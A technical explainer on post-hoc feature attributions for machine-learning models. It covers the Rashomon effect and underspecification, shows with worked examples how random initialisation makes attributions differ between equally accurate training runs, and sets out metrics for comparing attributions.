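# How post-hoc explanations depend on the trained model, and how much they vary between training runs

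## What a post-hoc explanation takes in, and why many models fit equally well

A post-hoc explanation describes what a machine-learning model's prediction depends on, and is computed after training with the model held fixed. The models are mostly neural networks, which are functions with a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure tunes until the outputs match known answers. A person can learn almost nothing about why one loan application scored badly by reading the weights. Explanation methods try to show why, most often with an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a score for its part in the prediction.

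Training involves chance, so repeating it gives a different network. Two networks with the same design and training data can predict new cases almost equally well and still receive different attributions for the same input. Whether that is a defect depends on what the reader wanted to learn from the attribution.

### Model, input and explainer

An explainer, the method that produces an explanation, is a function $E(f, x)$ of a trained model $f$ and an input $x$. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) treats the method as a variable alongside the model and the input. An explainer also has settings $s$ and often uses random draws $r$, so a fuller notation is $E(f, x; s, r)$. This notation includes neither the true label nor the process that generated the training data. Apart from any reference data in the settings,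 $E$ therefore conveys information about the world only through $f$.

Of the six explainers that recur in research on retrained networks, the input gradient takes the least computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's score for a class with respect to each pixel. Close to the input, the network is roughly a linear function with these derivatives as its coefficients, so a large absolute value marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot.

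Gradients can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable function that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

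$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion, which needs no derivatives. They covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and observed how the classifier's output changed. A sharp fall in the output means the prediction depended on the covered region.

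SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the features join one at a time, credit each with the change it makes to the model's expected output, and average over all orders of joining:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right]$$

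Here $M$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over the orderings, $S^R$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Because the number of sets doubles with every added feature, Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, queries the model on a sample of them and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression.

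*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which also uses a linear model. LIME deletes random parts of the input, runs $f$ on the altered copies, and fits the linear model to the predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the attribution. The user chooses the number of copies, how fast their weight falls with distance, and how many features the linear model may use.

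Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works inside the network. It begins with the output score and passes it backwards, each neuron $j$ sharing its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

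The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Because the procedure depends on how the network's units are connected, two networks that compute the same function can receive different relevance scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues object to it for this reason. Gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

An explanation method's settings can change its result even when the model and the input stay the same. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) apply integrated gradients to $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. The method gives each feature ½ with the baseline $(0, 0)$, but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both results are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such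 assumptions.

The random draws also add noise. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME was fairly robust to it because distant samples carry little weight. Müller and colleagues tested this by running each sampling method ten times on the same model and input. For networks that classify dry beans from 16 measurements, the average distance between two LIME attributions of the same prediction was 0.156 with 25 samples and 0.052 with 125. For Kernel SHAP, the distance fell from 0.61 to 0.16. The default sample sizes in Captum, a widely used software library, were too small for many of the networks, and the size needed varied between networks. Using more samples reduces this noise but not the differences between training runs.

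### What a training run leaves to chance

A training run starts from random weights, called the initialisation. It then goes through the data in small, shuffled batches and adjusts the weights after each one. Many runs also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one unit. A single random seed can control all three sources of randomness, or each can have its own seed.

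In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness by training pools of 100 networks in which only the initialisation, only the batch order or only the dropout pattern changed. They also trained pools in which all three changed together. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the networks in the pool where all three changed averaged 86.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points (at a batch size of 32). On ISOLET, a set of recordings of spoken letters, the mean was 86.4% and the standard deviation 1.5 points. Other studies let more vary. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, for example, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) also gave each run its own seed for data splits inside training.

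Two networks with similar accuracy can still err on different cases, so Müller and colleagues also compared output probabilities. They trained 100 small networks to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, varying only the initialisation. Mean accuracy was 95%. The average distance between the output distributions of two networks was 0.0019 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to choose among the networks by their predictions.

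### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this phenomenon the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four people give very different testimony about the same incident. His plainest example is choosing the best five-variable linear regression from 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and usually many of the resulting equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three such equations, and only one variable, $x_8$, appears in more than one of them.

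He reported the same of neural networks. He once trained a small network 100 times on three-dimensional data, starting from new random weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each giving a different picture of the data. He told this anecdote in two sentences and gave neither the data nor a measure of how much the pictures differed, but later studies use the same design.

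Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the idea into a definition. Fix a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a loss $L$ that measures prediction error, a reference model $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\mathrm{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \}$$

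where the expectation runs over the population from which the data $Z$ come. Most work on neural networks takes the best model in the class as the reference, so that the set holds every model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum.

In practice, researchers can't measure loss on the whole population or examine every model in the class. Instead, they estimate the loss on held-out data, train a pool of networks, and keep those that perform nearly as well as the best one. Apicella and colleagues call the result an empirical Rashomon set and stress that it contains only models that the chosen training procedure reaches. Its size also depends on how much worse than the best model the researchers allow a model to perform. Spieker and colleagues, who predicted the actions of vehicles in driving scenes, kept every model with at least 95% of the best model's performance. All 100 of their decision-tree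 models met this threshold, but only 32 of their 116 graph neural networks did.

Many models fit equally well partly because of the data. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one, or any mixture, with almost no loss of accuracy. Noise in the labels also hides small differences between models, and Apicella and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others in which noisier data went with larger Rashomon sets. The networks contribute too. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a network with more freedom than a function requires can represent that function with several sets of weights, and the initialisation may determine which set training reaches.

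### Explaining the model and explaining the data

People use attributions to learn what a particular model relies on, or to learn what in the world determines the label. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) separated these two questions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, while addressing a dispute over how SHAP should fill in the features not yet known when computing $v(S)$. The interventional version draws them independently of the known features, while the observational version draws them from the values that usually accompany the known features. A feature the model never uses always gets zero from the interventional version, but the observational version can give it credit for being correlated with a feature the model does use. In a linear model of five-year mortality that left out body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index some credit.

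Chen and colleagues argue that each version suits one of the questions, and they tested this with two examples. In the first, a rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model. The researchers used records from a lending site to train a model of default, ranked each applicant's features by each version's SHAP values, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. In the second, a cancer biologist wants to find genes rather than understand one fitted model. The researchers took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

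An attribution can be correct about the model and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. The explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no bearing on how the two subjects differ. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

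Suppose that repayment of a loan depends on income plus chance, and that the lender also records income tax paid, which has a correlation of 0.98 with income but no effect of its own on repayment. The two features are jointly normal, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance part of repayment also has variance 1. One training run produces a network that computes $f_A = \text{income}$, and another produces a network that computes $f_B = 0.98 \times \text{tax}$. Their expected squared errors are 1.00 and 1.04, so both belong to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.05. For an applicant two standard deviations above the mean on both features, SHAP gives the following values.

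| Model | Expected error | Interventional SHAP (income, tax) | Observational SHAP (income, tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_A$ | 1.00 | 2.00, 0 | 1.02, 0.98 |
| $f_B$ | 1.04 | 0, 1.96 | 0.96, 1.00 |

The interventional attributions for $f_A$ and $f_B$ have nothing in common, yet each is exactly right about its own model. If the lender deploys $f_B$, tax moves the applicant's score, and an explanation that named income would be false. As an answer to what determines repayment, the attribution for $f_B$ is wrong, and the one for $f_A$ is right only because training happened to end there. The lender cannot tell from accuracy whether its model's attribution is right about repayment. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes more generally that when many models are equally good, an analyst cannot determine which one generated the data. Fisher and colleagues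 are a little more hopeful. They study the whole set of well-performing models because some may give a variable the same importance as the true process does.

### Stability and quality

The observational columns of the table agree closely across the two runs, but they give about half the credit to tax, which has no effect by construction. That may suit a biologist listing candidates for laboratory testing, but it does not identify the cause. Agreement between runs is therefore separate from correctness. Explanation stability is how similar the explanations for one input are across training runs. Explanation quality is how well an explanation meets a stated standard, such as finding a known cause of the label or matching the behaviour of $f$.

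Explanations can easily be stable without being good. An explainer that returned the same scores for every model and every input would be perfectly stable. Every training run can also learn the same shortcut in the data, such as the word "Posting", so retraining the newsgroup classifier with new seeds would probably yield the same misleading words. Low stability may reflect real differences between models, as with $f_A$ and $f_B$, or sampling noise in the explainer. Apicella and colleagues caution that even clear disagreement between attributions does not prove that two networks work by different causal mechanisms.

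Stability is also easier to measure than quality, because it requires only several trained models and a way to compare their attributions. Measuring quality requires a reference to check the attributions against, which ordinary datasets seldom provide. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the input. With a simulated label, like the one Chen and colleagues built from 40 genes, the right features are known, but a poor score can still come from the model, the explainer or both.

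## How models with the same predictions come to have different explanations

Part of a model's random initial weights can remain after training without changing its predictions on the data. An attribution divides a prediction among the features, and these leftover weights can change the features' shares but not their total. In linear regression, this effect can be calculated exactly.

### The part of the initial weights that training never changes

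Take a linear model with weights $w$, training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ as the rows of a matrix $X$, and labels $y$. Gradient descent reduces the squared error by repeating the step

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta X^\top (Xw_k - y) = w_k - \eta \sum_i (w_k \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. Now split the initial weights $w_0$ into a part that is itself a weighted sum of training inputs and a remainder $w_\perp$ at right angles to all of them. No step changes $w_\perp$. It has no effect on the training predictions either, because $w_\perp \cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. If some weights fit the labels exactly and the step size is small enough, gradient descent ends at

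$$w_\infty = w^\dagger + w_\perp$$

where $w^\dagger$ is the shortest weight vector that fits. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, derive this and point out that $w_\infty$ is the exact solution closest to the starting point. A start at zero has no remainder, so gradient descent then reaches $w^\dagger$ itself, as *Fit without fear* (2021) explains. With a random start, according to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), the initialisation fixes the component that the data do not "see".

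Suppose that two features always have the same value, so that every input is $(t, t)$, and that the label is $2t$. The model predicts $(w_1 + w_2)t$, so any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Both weights have the same gradient, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and $w_1 - w_2$ stays fixed. A run that starts at $(0.6, -0.4)$ adds 0.9 to each weight and ends at $(1.5, 0.5)$. A second run that starts at $(-0.4, 0.6)$ ends at $(0.5, 1.5)$, which gives the same predictions with the two weights swapped.

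| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (0.6, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.6) |
| Remainder $w_\perp$ | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Final weights | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Output at (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Output at (1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

The two models agree on every input of the form $(t, t)$, but their explanations rank different features first. The remainder contributes $+0.5t$ through one feature and $-0.5t$ through the other. These contributions cancel in the prediction, but the attribution lists them separately. The difference between the explanations comes from the initialisation alone. Shuffling the data into small batches would not change the final weights of either run, since each batch's gradient is also a weighted sum of training inputs.

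If both initial weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the first final weight is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, and the second is 2 minus the first. The two features are equally likely to rank first, whatever the value of $\sigma$. Smaller initial weights narrow the gap between the scores without making the ranking more stable. With $\sigma = 1$, one of the two features receives a negative score (at a positive $t$) in about 16% of runs.

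### Correlated features

Real features are seldom identical. When two features differ even slightly, the data determine $w_1 - w_2$, but gradient descent may take a long time to find it. Let both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Averaged over the data, each step multiplies the remaining error in $w_1 + w_2$ by $1 - \eta(1 + \rho)$ and the remaining error in $w_1 - w_2$ by $1 - \eta(1 - \rho)$. For income and income tax in the earlier loan example, $\rho$ was 0.98. With a step size of 0.5, the two factors are 0.01 and 0.99. After 20 steps, the error in the sum is almost zero, while 82% of the initial error in the difference remains. This has little effect on accuracy, since an error of 0.8 in $w_1 - w_2$ raises the expected squared error by about 0.006, against a noise variance of 1. A run that stops when the loss levels off will therefore keep much of the error in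 $w_1 - w_2$ that came from its random starting weights.

The worked example also has a symmetry that extends to nonlinear models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider two features that can be swapped without changing the joint distribution of features and label. If a model relies more on one of them, swapping the two inputs before they enter it gives a new model with exactly the same expected loss, but with the two features' importance scores swapped. In a neural network, this only means exchanging the weights attached to the two inputs, so the new model belongs to the same class as the original.

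They then show that no ranking of the features can at once match each model's own importance scores, stay the same across models, and decide the order of every pair. If a fixed ranking puts feature $j$ above feature $k$, it is wrong about some equally good model that relies more on $k$. The opposite order is wrong about another model, so a fixed ranking can avoid the contradiction only by leaving the pair tied.

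The proof is sound, but the symmetry argument covers fewer cases than the phrase "under collinearity" in the paper's subtitle suggests. Income and tax are highly correlated, but they are not interchangeable, because only income affects repayment. Models that rank them in opposite orders therefore exist within a small tolerance of the best loss, rather than at exactly equal loss. The existence of a swapped model also does not show how often training produces it. Caraker and colleagues argue that a training procedure that treats the two features alike must produce each order half the time if exact ties have probability zero, but they call their argument for that condition informal. For neural networks, their result assumes that training lets one feature in each correlated group dominate, with the size of the imbalance depending on the architecture. Their importance scores also describe a model's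 reliance on a feature over a whole dataset, while most attributions concern a single input.

### Disagreement away from the data

Runs A and B differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, where the two features have different values. Most explainers evaluate the model on such inputs. Occlusion, for example, might replace the first feature of $(1, 1)$ with 0 and evaluate the model at $(0, 1)$. Run A's output falls from 2 to 0.5, but run B's falls only to 1.5. LIME and interventional SHAP also combine feature values that may never occur together, and an input gradient measures the effect of changing one feature while holding the other fixed. Observational SHAP fills in the missing feature with values that occur alongside the known one, so it only uses outputs on the line $(t, t)$. When $t$ averages zero, it gives both features a score of 1 in both runs. Two models that agree on all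 realistic inputs can therefore receive different attributions for one of those inputs when the explainer also uses outputs on unrealistic ones.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where the wrong feature predicts the label in the training data, such as the ink surgeons often use to mark suspicious skin lesions, so every run learns the same fault. When a pipeline is underspecified, the faults can differ from run to run.

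D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average duration of infection $D$. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so only that difference can be estimated from the data. A transmission rate of 0.3 with a duration of 10 days fits as well as a rate of 0.7 with a duration of 2 days. When they fitted the model by gradient descent, the pair they got depended on the starting value of $D$. Two pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

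A second example, closer to neural networks, is a model with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. In the limit of many data points and hidden units, two such models with different random layers have indistinguishable test errors, but the functions they compute differ almost as much as that level of error permits. The researchers could choose a small shift of the inputs that tripled one model's error and hardly affected the other's.

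The third example uses real genetic data, in which many variants are nearly collinear. Analysts usually group correlated variants and keep one representative of each group in a linear risk score. The researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure with different representatives. All had similar errors on British test subjects from the UK Biobank, but their errors on non-British subjects varied far more. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.135. The experiment measured performance rather than attributions, but attributions would also differ between the scores, because a linear score's predictions can be attributed only to the variants it contains.

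The researchers retrained deep networks several times with small changes to the training pipeline, such as a new random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in their seed and reached 75.9% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, give or take 0.11 percentage points. Across vision, language and medical records, tests under altered conditions revealed differences between models that were not visible in their ordinary accuracy figures. This is good evidence that deep networks with matching accuracy disagree outside their training distribution. The inference that their attributions also disagree is based on how explainers work, and other studies have measured this disagreement directly.

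### How attributions vary in very wide networks

For very wide networks, theory gives the distribution of the trained function over initialisations. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that the weights of such a network move so little in training that its output is almost linear in the change of the weights:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0)$$

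Here $\theta_0$ are the initial weights and $f_0$ is the function the network computes before training. The linearised network can still be nonlinear in $x$, but it is linear in the weights, so the argument from linear regression carries over, with $\nabla_\theta f_0(x_i)$ in place of the training input $x_i$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves that gradient descent takes the linearised network to the zero-loss solution closest to its initial weights.

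The trained function depends on the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_0(x')$, which measures how much a training step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. In the limit of infinite width the kernel is the same for every initialisation. With squared loss and unlimited training, the network arrives at

$$f_\infty(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1} y \;+\; r(x), \qquad r(x) = f_0(x) - \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1} f_0(X)$$

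The term containing the labels $y$ is the same in every run. The term $r(x)$ is the random initial function $f_0(x)$ minus the part that the kernel can reconstruct from the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. $r$ is zero at every training input, so all runs fit the labels. Where the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs are small, $r(x)$ is close to $f_0(x)$.

The input gradient of the trained network contains $\nabla r(x)$. This term is generally not zero even at a training input, where $r(x) = 0$, because a function can pass through zero with any slope. Wide networks can therefore make identical predictions on the training data but have different input gradients there.

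The size of the variation also follows. Over random initialisations $f_0$ is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and Lee and colleagues show that $f_\infty$ is one too. They found that the formula matched the spread of predictions across real networks of finite width trained from different starts. Kim and Yang (2023), in *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network*, proved that the outputs and input gradients of a wide network with smooth activations are jointly Gaussian at initialisation, and that the covariances of the gradients come from differentiating the covariance of the outputs. Differentiation is a linear operation, so the same rule extends to the trained function. If $\Sigma(x, x')$ is the covariance of $f_\infty(x)$ and $f_\infty(x')$ across runs, then the gradients with respect to features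 $a$ and $b$ have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left[\frac{\partial f_\infty(x)}{\partial x_a}, \frac{\partial f_\infty(x)}{\partial x_b}\right] = \left.\frac{\partial^2 \Sigma(x, x')}{\partial x_a\, \partial x'_b}\right|_{x' = x}$$

Integrated gradients are also linear in the function. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proved that integrated gradients of a Gaussian process are Gaussian. In their model the uncertainty comes from limited data, but the same mathematics applies when the uncertainty comes from random initialisation. In their linear example, the standard deviation of a feature's attribution is the standard deviation of its weight times the feature's distance from the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects both the average attribution and how much attributions vary between runs.

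These results allow a rough calculation of how often rankings flip. Suppose that the scores of two features differ by $\Delta$ on average over training runs, and that the difference has standard deviation $s$. A run reverses the average order with probability $p = \Phi(-\Delta/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. When $\Delta = s$, about 27% of pairs of runs disagree. Features with similar average scores will often change places, while a feature that is far ahead will keep its rank. This calculation applies to signed scores. Rankings by absolute value need a different formula because an absolute value is not linear in the function.

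*On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) notes that most of the recent theory of wide networks uses a mirrored initialisation, which makes the network's output zero everywhere before training. This sets the random term $r$ in the infinite-width formula to zero, so all runs would learn the same function and receive the same attributions. The paper proves that with an ordinary random initialisation, training follows kernel regression that starts from the random initial function.

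### Where the linear argument stops applying

The linear approximation requires that the network change little during training. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bound this change for squared loss. They assume that, in a ball around the initial weights, the matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights varies slowly and has singular values between two positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gradient descent then fits the data and ends at most $4\beta/\alpha$ times as far from the initial weights as the nearest solution is. The bound is weak when $\beta$ is much larger than $\alpha$, as it is when some training examples are nearly redundant.

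Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, a loss that compares predicted probabilities with the labels. If each label puts probability 1 on one class and 0 on the rest, only infinite scores can fit the labels exactly, so the weights keep moving and leave the region where the linear approximation holds. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, proved that the approximation holds for wide networks if the labels give every class some probability or if training penalizes distance from the initial weights. They also derived a way to sample trained classifiers without training them, and the samples closely matched networks retrained from different initial weights. But their formula is nonlinear in the initial outputs, so the simple Gaussian result for attributions under squared loss does not carry over to cross-entropy.

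The penalty they analyse pulls weights back towards their initial values. Weight decay, which is much more common, pulls them towards zero. In the example with inputs $(t, t)$, weight decay of strength $\lambda$ multiplies $w_1 - w_2$ by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. After enough steps the two weights are equal, and the explanation no longer depends on the random start.

Experiments on practical networks support this. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of 25 different sizes, with ten seeds for each. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every size, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 epochs barely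 changed this gap in test accuracy. The gap was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, and zero with a well-tuned standard recipe that combined a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images.

The standard recipe does not necessarily make explanations agree across seeds as well. Das and colleagues averaged accuracy over the seeds at each size and compared the averages. Two seeds could give networks with equal accuracy but quite different functions without affecting this measure. Using Adam in the two-feature example shows how the scale and direction of the starting weights can have different effects. Both weights have identical gradients, so Adam gives them identical steps, and $w_1 - w_2$ keeps its initial value, as before.

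The linear theory also fails to explain much of what makes deep networks useful. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* finds that, with an ordinary random start, the test error of a wide network that the theory describes can shrink no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ features. For images, which have thousands of pixel values, this rate means almost no improvement as examples are added. Networks that do better must change their internal features in training, and then $w_\perp$ no longer has an exact counterpart. Seeds can still matter for another reason. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, suggest that the loss has many equally good minima, several of which correspond to distinct rationales for the same predictions.

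### Identical labels with arbitrary gradients

Black and colleagues, whose main subject is combining retrained networks into ensembles that may abstain, also prove how little the labels assigned by a classifier restrict its gradients. Let $H(x) = \mathrm{sign}(h(x))$ be a classifier with labels $-1$ and $1$, and let $g$ be any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. For every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a function $\hat h$ whose sign gives the same labels as $H$, and whose gradient equals that of $g$ at every point more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary. (The published statement has a single $\hat h$ serve every $\epsilon$, but the proof builds it for a given one.)

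The construction shifts $g$ up or down until it has the right sign:

1. Divide the input space into connected regions in which $H$ assigns a single label.
2. In each region labelled $1$, use $g(x) - \inf g + c$, where $\inf g$ is the greatest lower bound of $g$ and $c$ is a small positive constant. The result is at least $c$, so its sign is positive.
3. In each region labelled $-1$, use $g(x) - \sup g - c$, where $\sup g$ is the least upper bound. The result is at most $-c$.
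4. Within $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary, multiply the shifted function by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The factor falls from 1 to 0, so the pieces meet at zero and $\hat h$ is continuous.

Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so $\hat h$ has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in the strip of step 4.

Suppose $H$ assigns the label $1$ exactly when $x_1 > 0$, and let $g(x) = \sin x_2$. Away from the boundary, $\hat h$ is $\sin x_2 + 1 + c$ on the positive side and $\sin x_2 - 1 - c$ on the negative side. Its gradient with respect to $x_1$ is zero there, so a gradient attribution would attribute the score entirely to $x_2$, even though $x_1$ alone decides the label. The attribution would correctly describe how small changes in the input affect the score of $\hat h$, but it would not help someone who wanted to know why the input received its label.

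Explainers that compare more distant inputs are less affected by this. If integrated gradients start from a baseline with the other label, the path must cross the strip, where the score rises steeply along $x_1$, so $x_1$ does receive credit. The theorem lets the gradient vary freely at individual points, but the total change in score between two points still constrains any attributions that sum to it.

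The theorem establishes that such pairs of classifiers exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Its construction does not resemble training, since it starts from a finished classifier and an arbitrary $g$. Black and colleagues say that it "points to the possibility" of models with similar quality and arbitrarily different gradients, and they use experiments to find out how often retrained networks differ. The proof also assumes that a network of ReLU units, the most common type, can compute every continuous, piecewise differentiable function. Such networks are piecewise linear, so in general they could only approximate $\hat h$. The proof covers only two classes.

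The theorem is also limited because it concerns labels, while training usually depends on scores. Black and colleagues expect models with identical predictions to have similar loss, but the construction does not ensure this. The values of $\hat h$ come from $g$, so $\hat h$ may be confident where $h$ was not, and their cross-entropy losses would then differ. Two models with the same scores throughout a region must also have the same gradients there. (Equal probabilities over several classes are not enough, because adding the same function to every class score can change the gradients of the scores without changing the probabilities.) But equal scores on a finite test set do not constrain the gradients at those points, as runs A and B and the wide networks demonstrate.

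## Measuring variation between runs and separating its sources

To find out how much attributions depend on the training run, researchers train the same network many times and compare the attributions for the same input. They need a measure of similarity, and two reasonable measures can give very different results for the same pair of attributions. They also need to know how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the explainer's random draws.

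### Comparing two attributions

Let $a$ and $b$ be the attributions of one input under two training runs, each with a score for every one of $d$ features. Let $T_k(a)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in $a$. Four measures are common:

- Top-k overlap, $|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)| / k$, is the share of the highest-scored features that the two attributions have in common.
- Sign agreement is the share of features whose scores have the same sign in both.
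- Rank correlation compares the order of the scores. If $D_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in $a$ and $b$, and there are no ties, it equals $1 - 6\sum_i D_i^2 / (d(d^2-1))$. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and near 0 for unrelated orders.
- Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$, compares the scores themselves.

Suppose that the first run gives four features the scores (4, 3, 1, −1). The table compares this attribution with four others.

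| Second attribution | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Rank correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores doubled: (8, 6, 2, −2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| First two exchanged: (3, 4, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Signs reversed: (−4, −3, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 10.4 |
| 2 subtracted from each: (2, 1, −1, −3) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 4.0 |

Euclidean distance is larger for the doubled scores than for the exchanged ones, although doubling doesn't change the features' relative importance. Rescaling every attribution to the same length first avoids this. Top-k overlap ignores signs, so it is perfect even when every feature pushes the prediction the opposite way. Rank correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every score, although this can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it.

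Some studies use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between $a$ and $b$, but it is misleadingly high when all scores are positive and similar in size. Two unrelated sets of positive scores have a cosine of about 0.96 if each set's standard deviation is a fifth of its mean. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.963 between an image classifier's built-in explanation maps before and after its weights were replaced with random ones. The overlap of the top 10% of image patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.

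The top-k overlap expected by chance is $k/d$, because if $b$ ranks the $d$ features at random, each of $a$'s top $k$ features has probability $k/d$ of being in $b$'s top $k$. For the top quarter of the features, this is 0.25 regardless of $d$. When $d$ is small, the overlap on single inputs varies widely around this average. With 16 features, two random attributions share at least two of their top four about 24% of the time, so an overlap of 0.5 on one input is weak evidence of better-than-chance agreement, but an average of 0.5 over hundreds of inputs is strong evidence.

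A related measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of shared top features by the number that appear in either top set. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) reports a median of 0.67 for the top five features of a model that detects network intrusions, meaning four of the five stayed the same. The cosine similarity for the same attributions was 0.997. The study slightly altered the inputs instead of retraining the model, but the two measures would differ in the same way between training runs.

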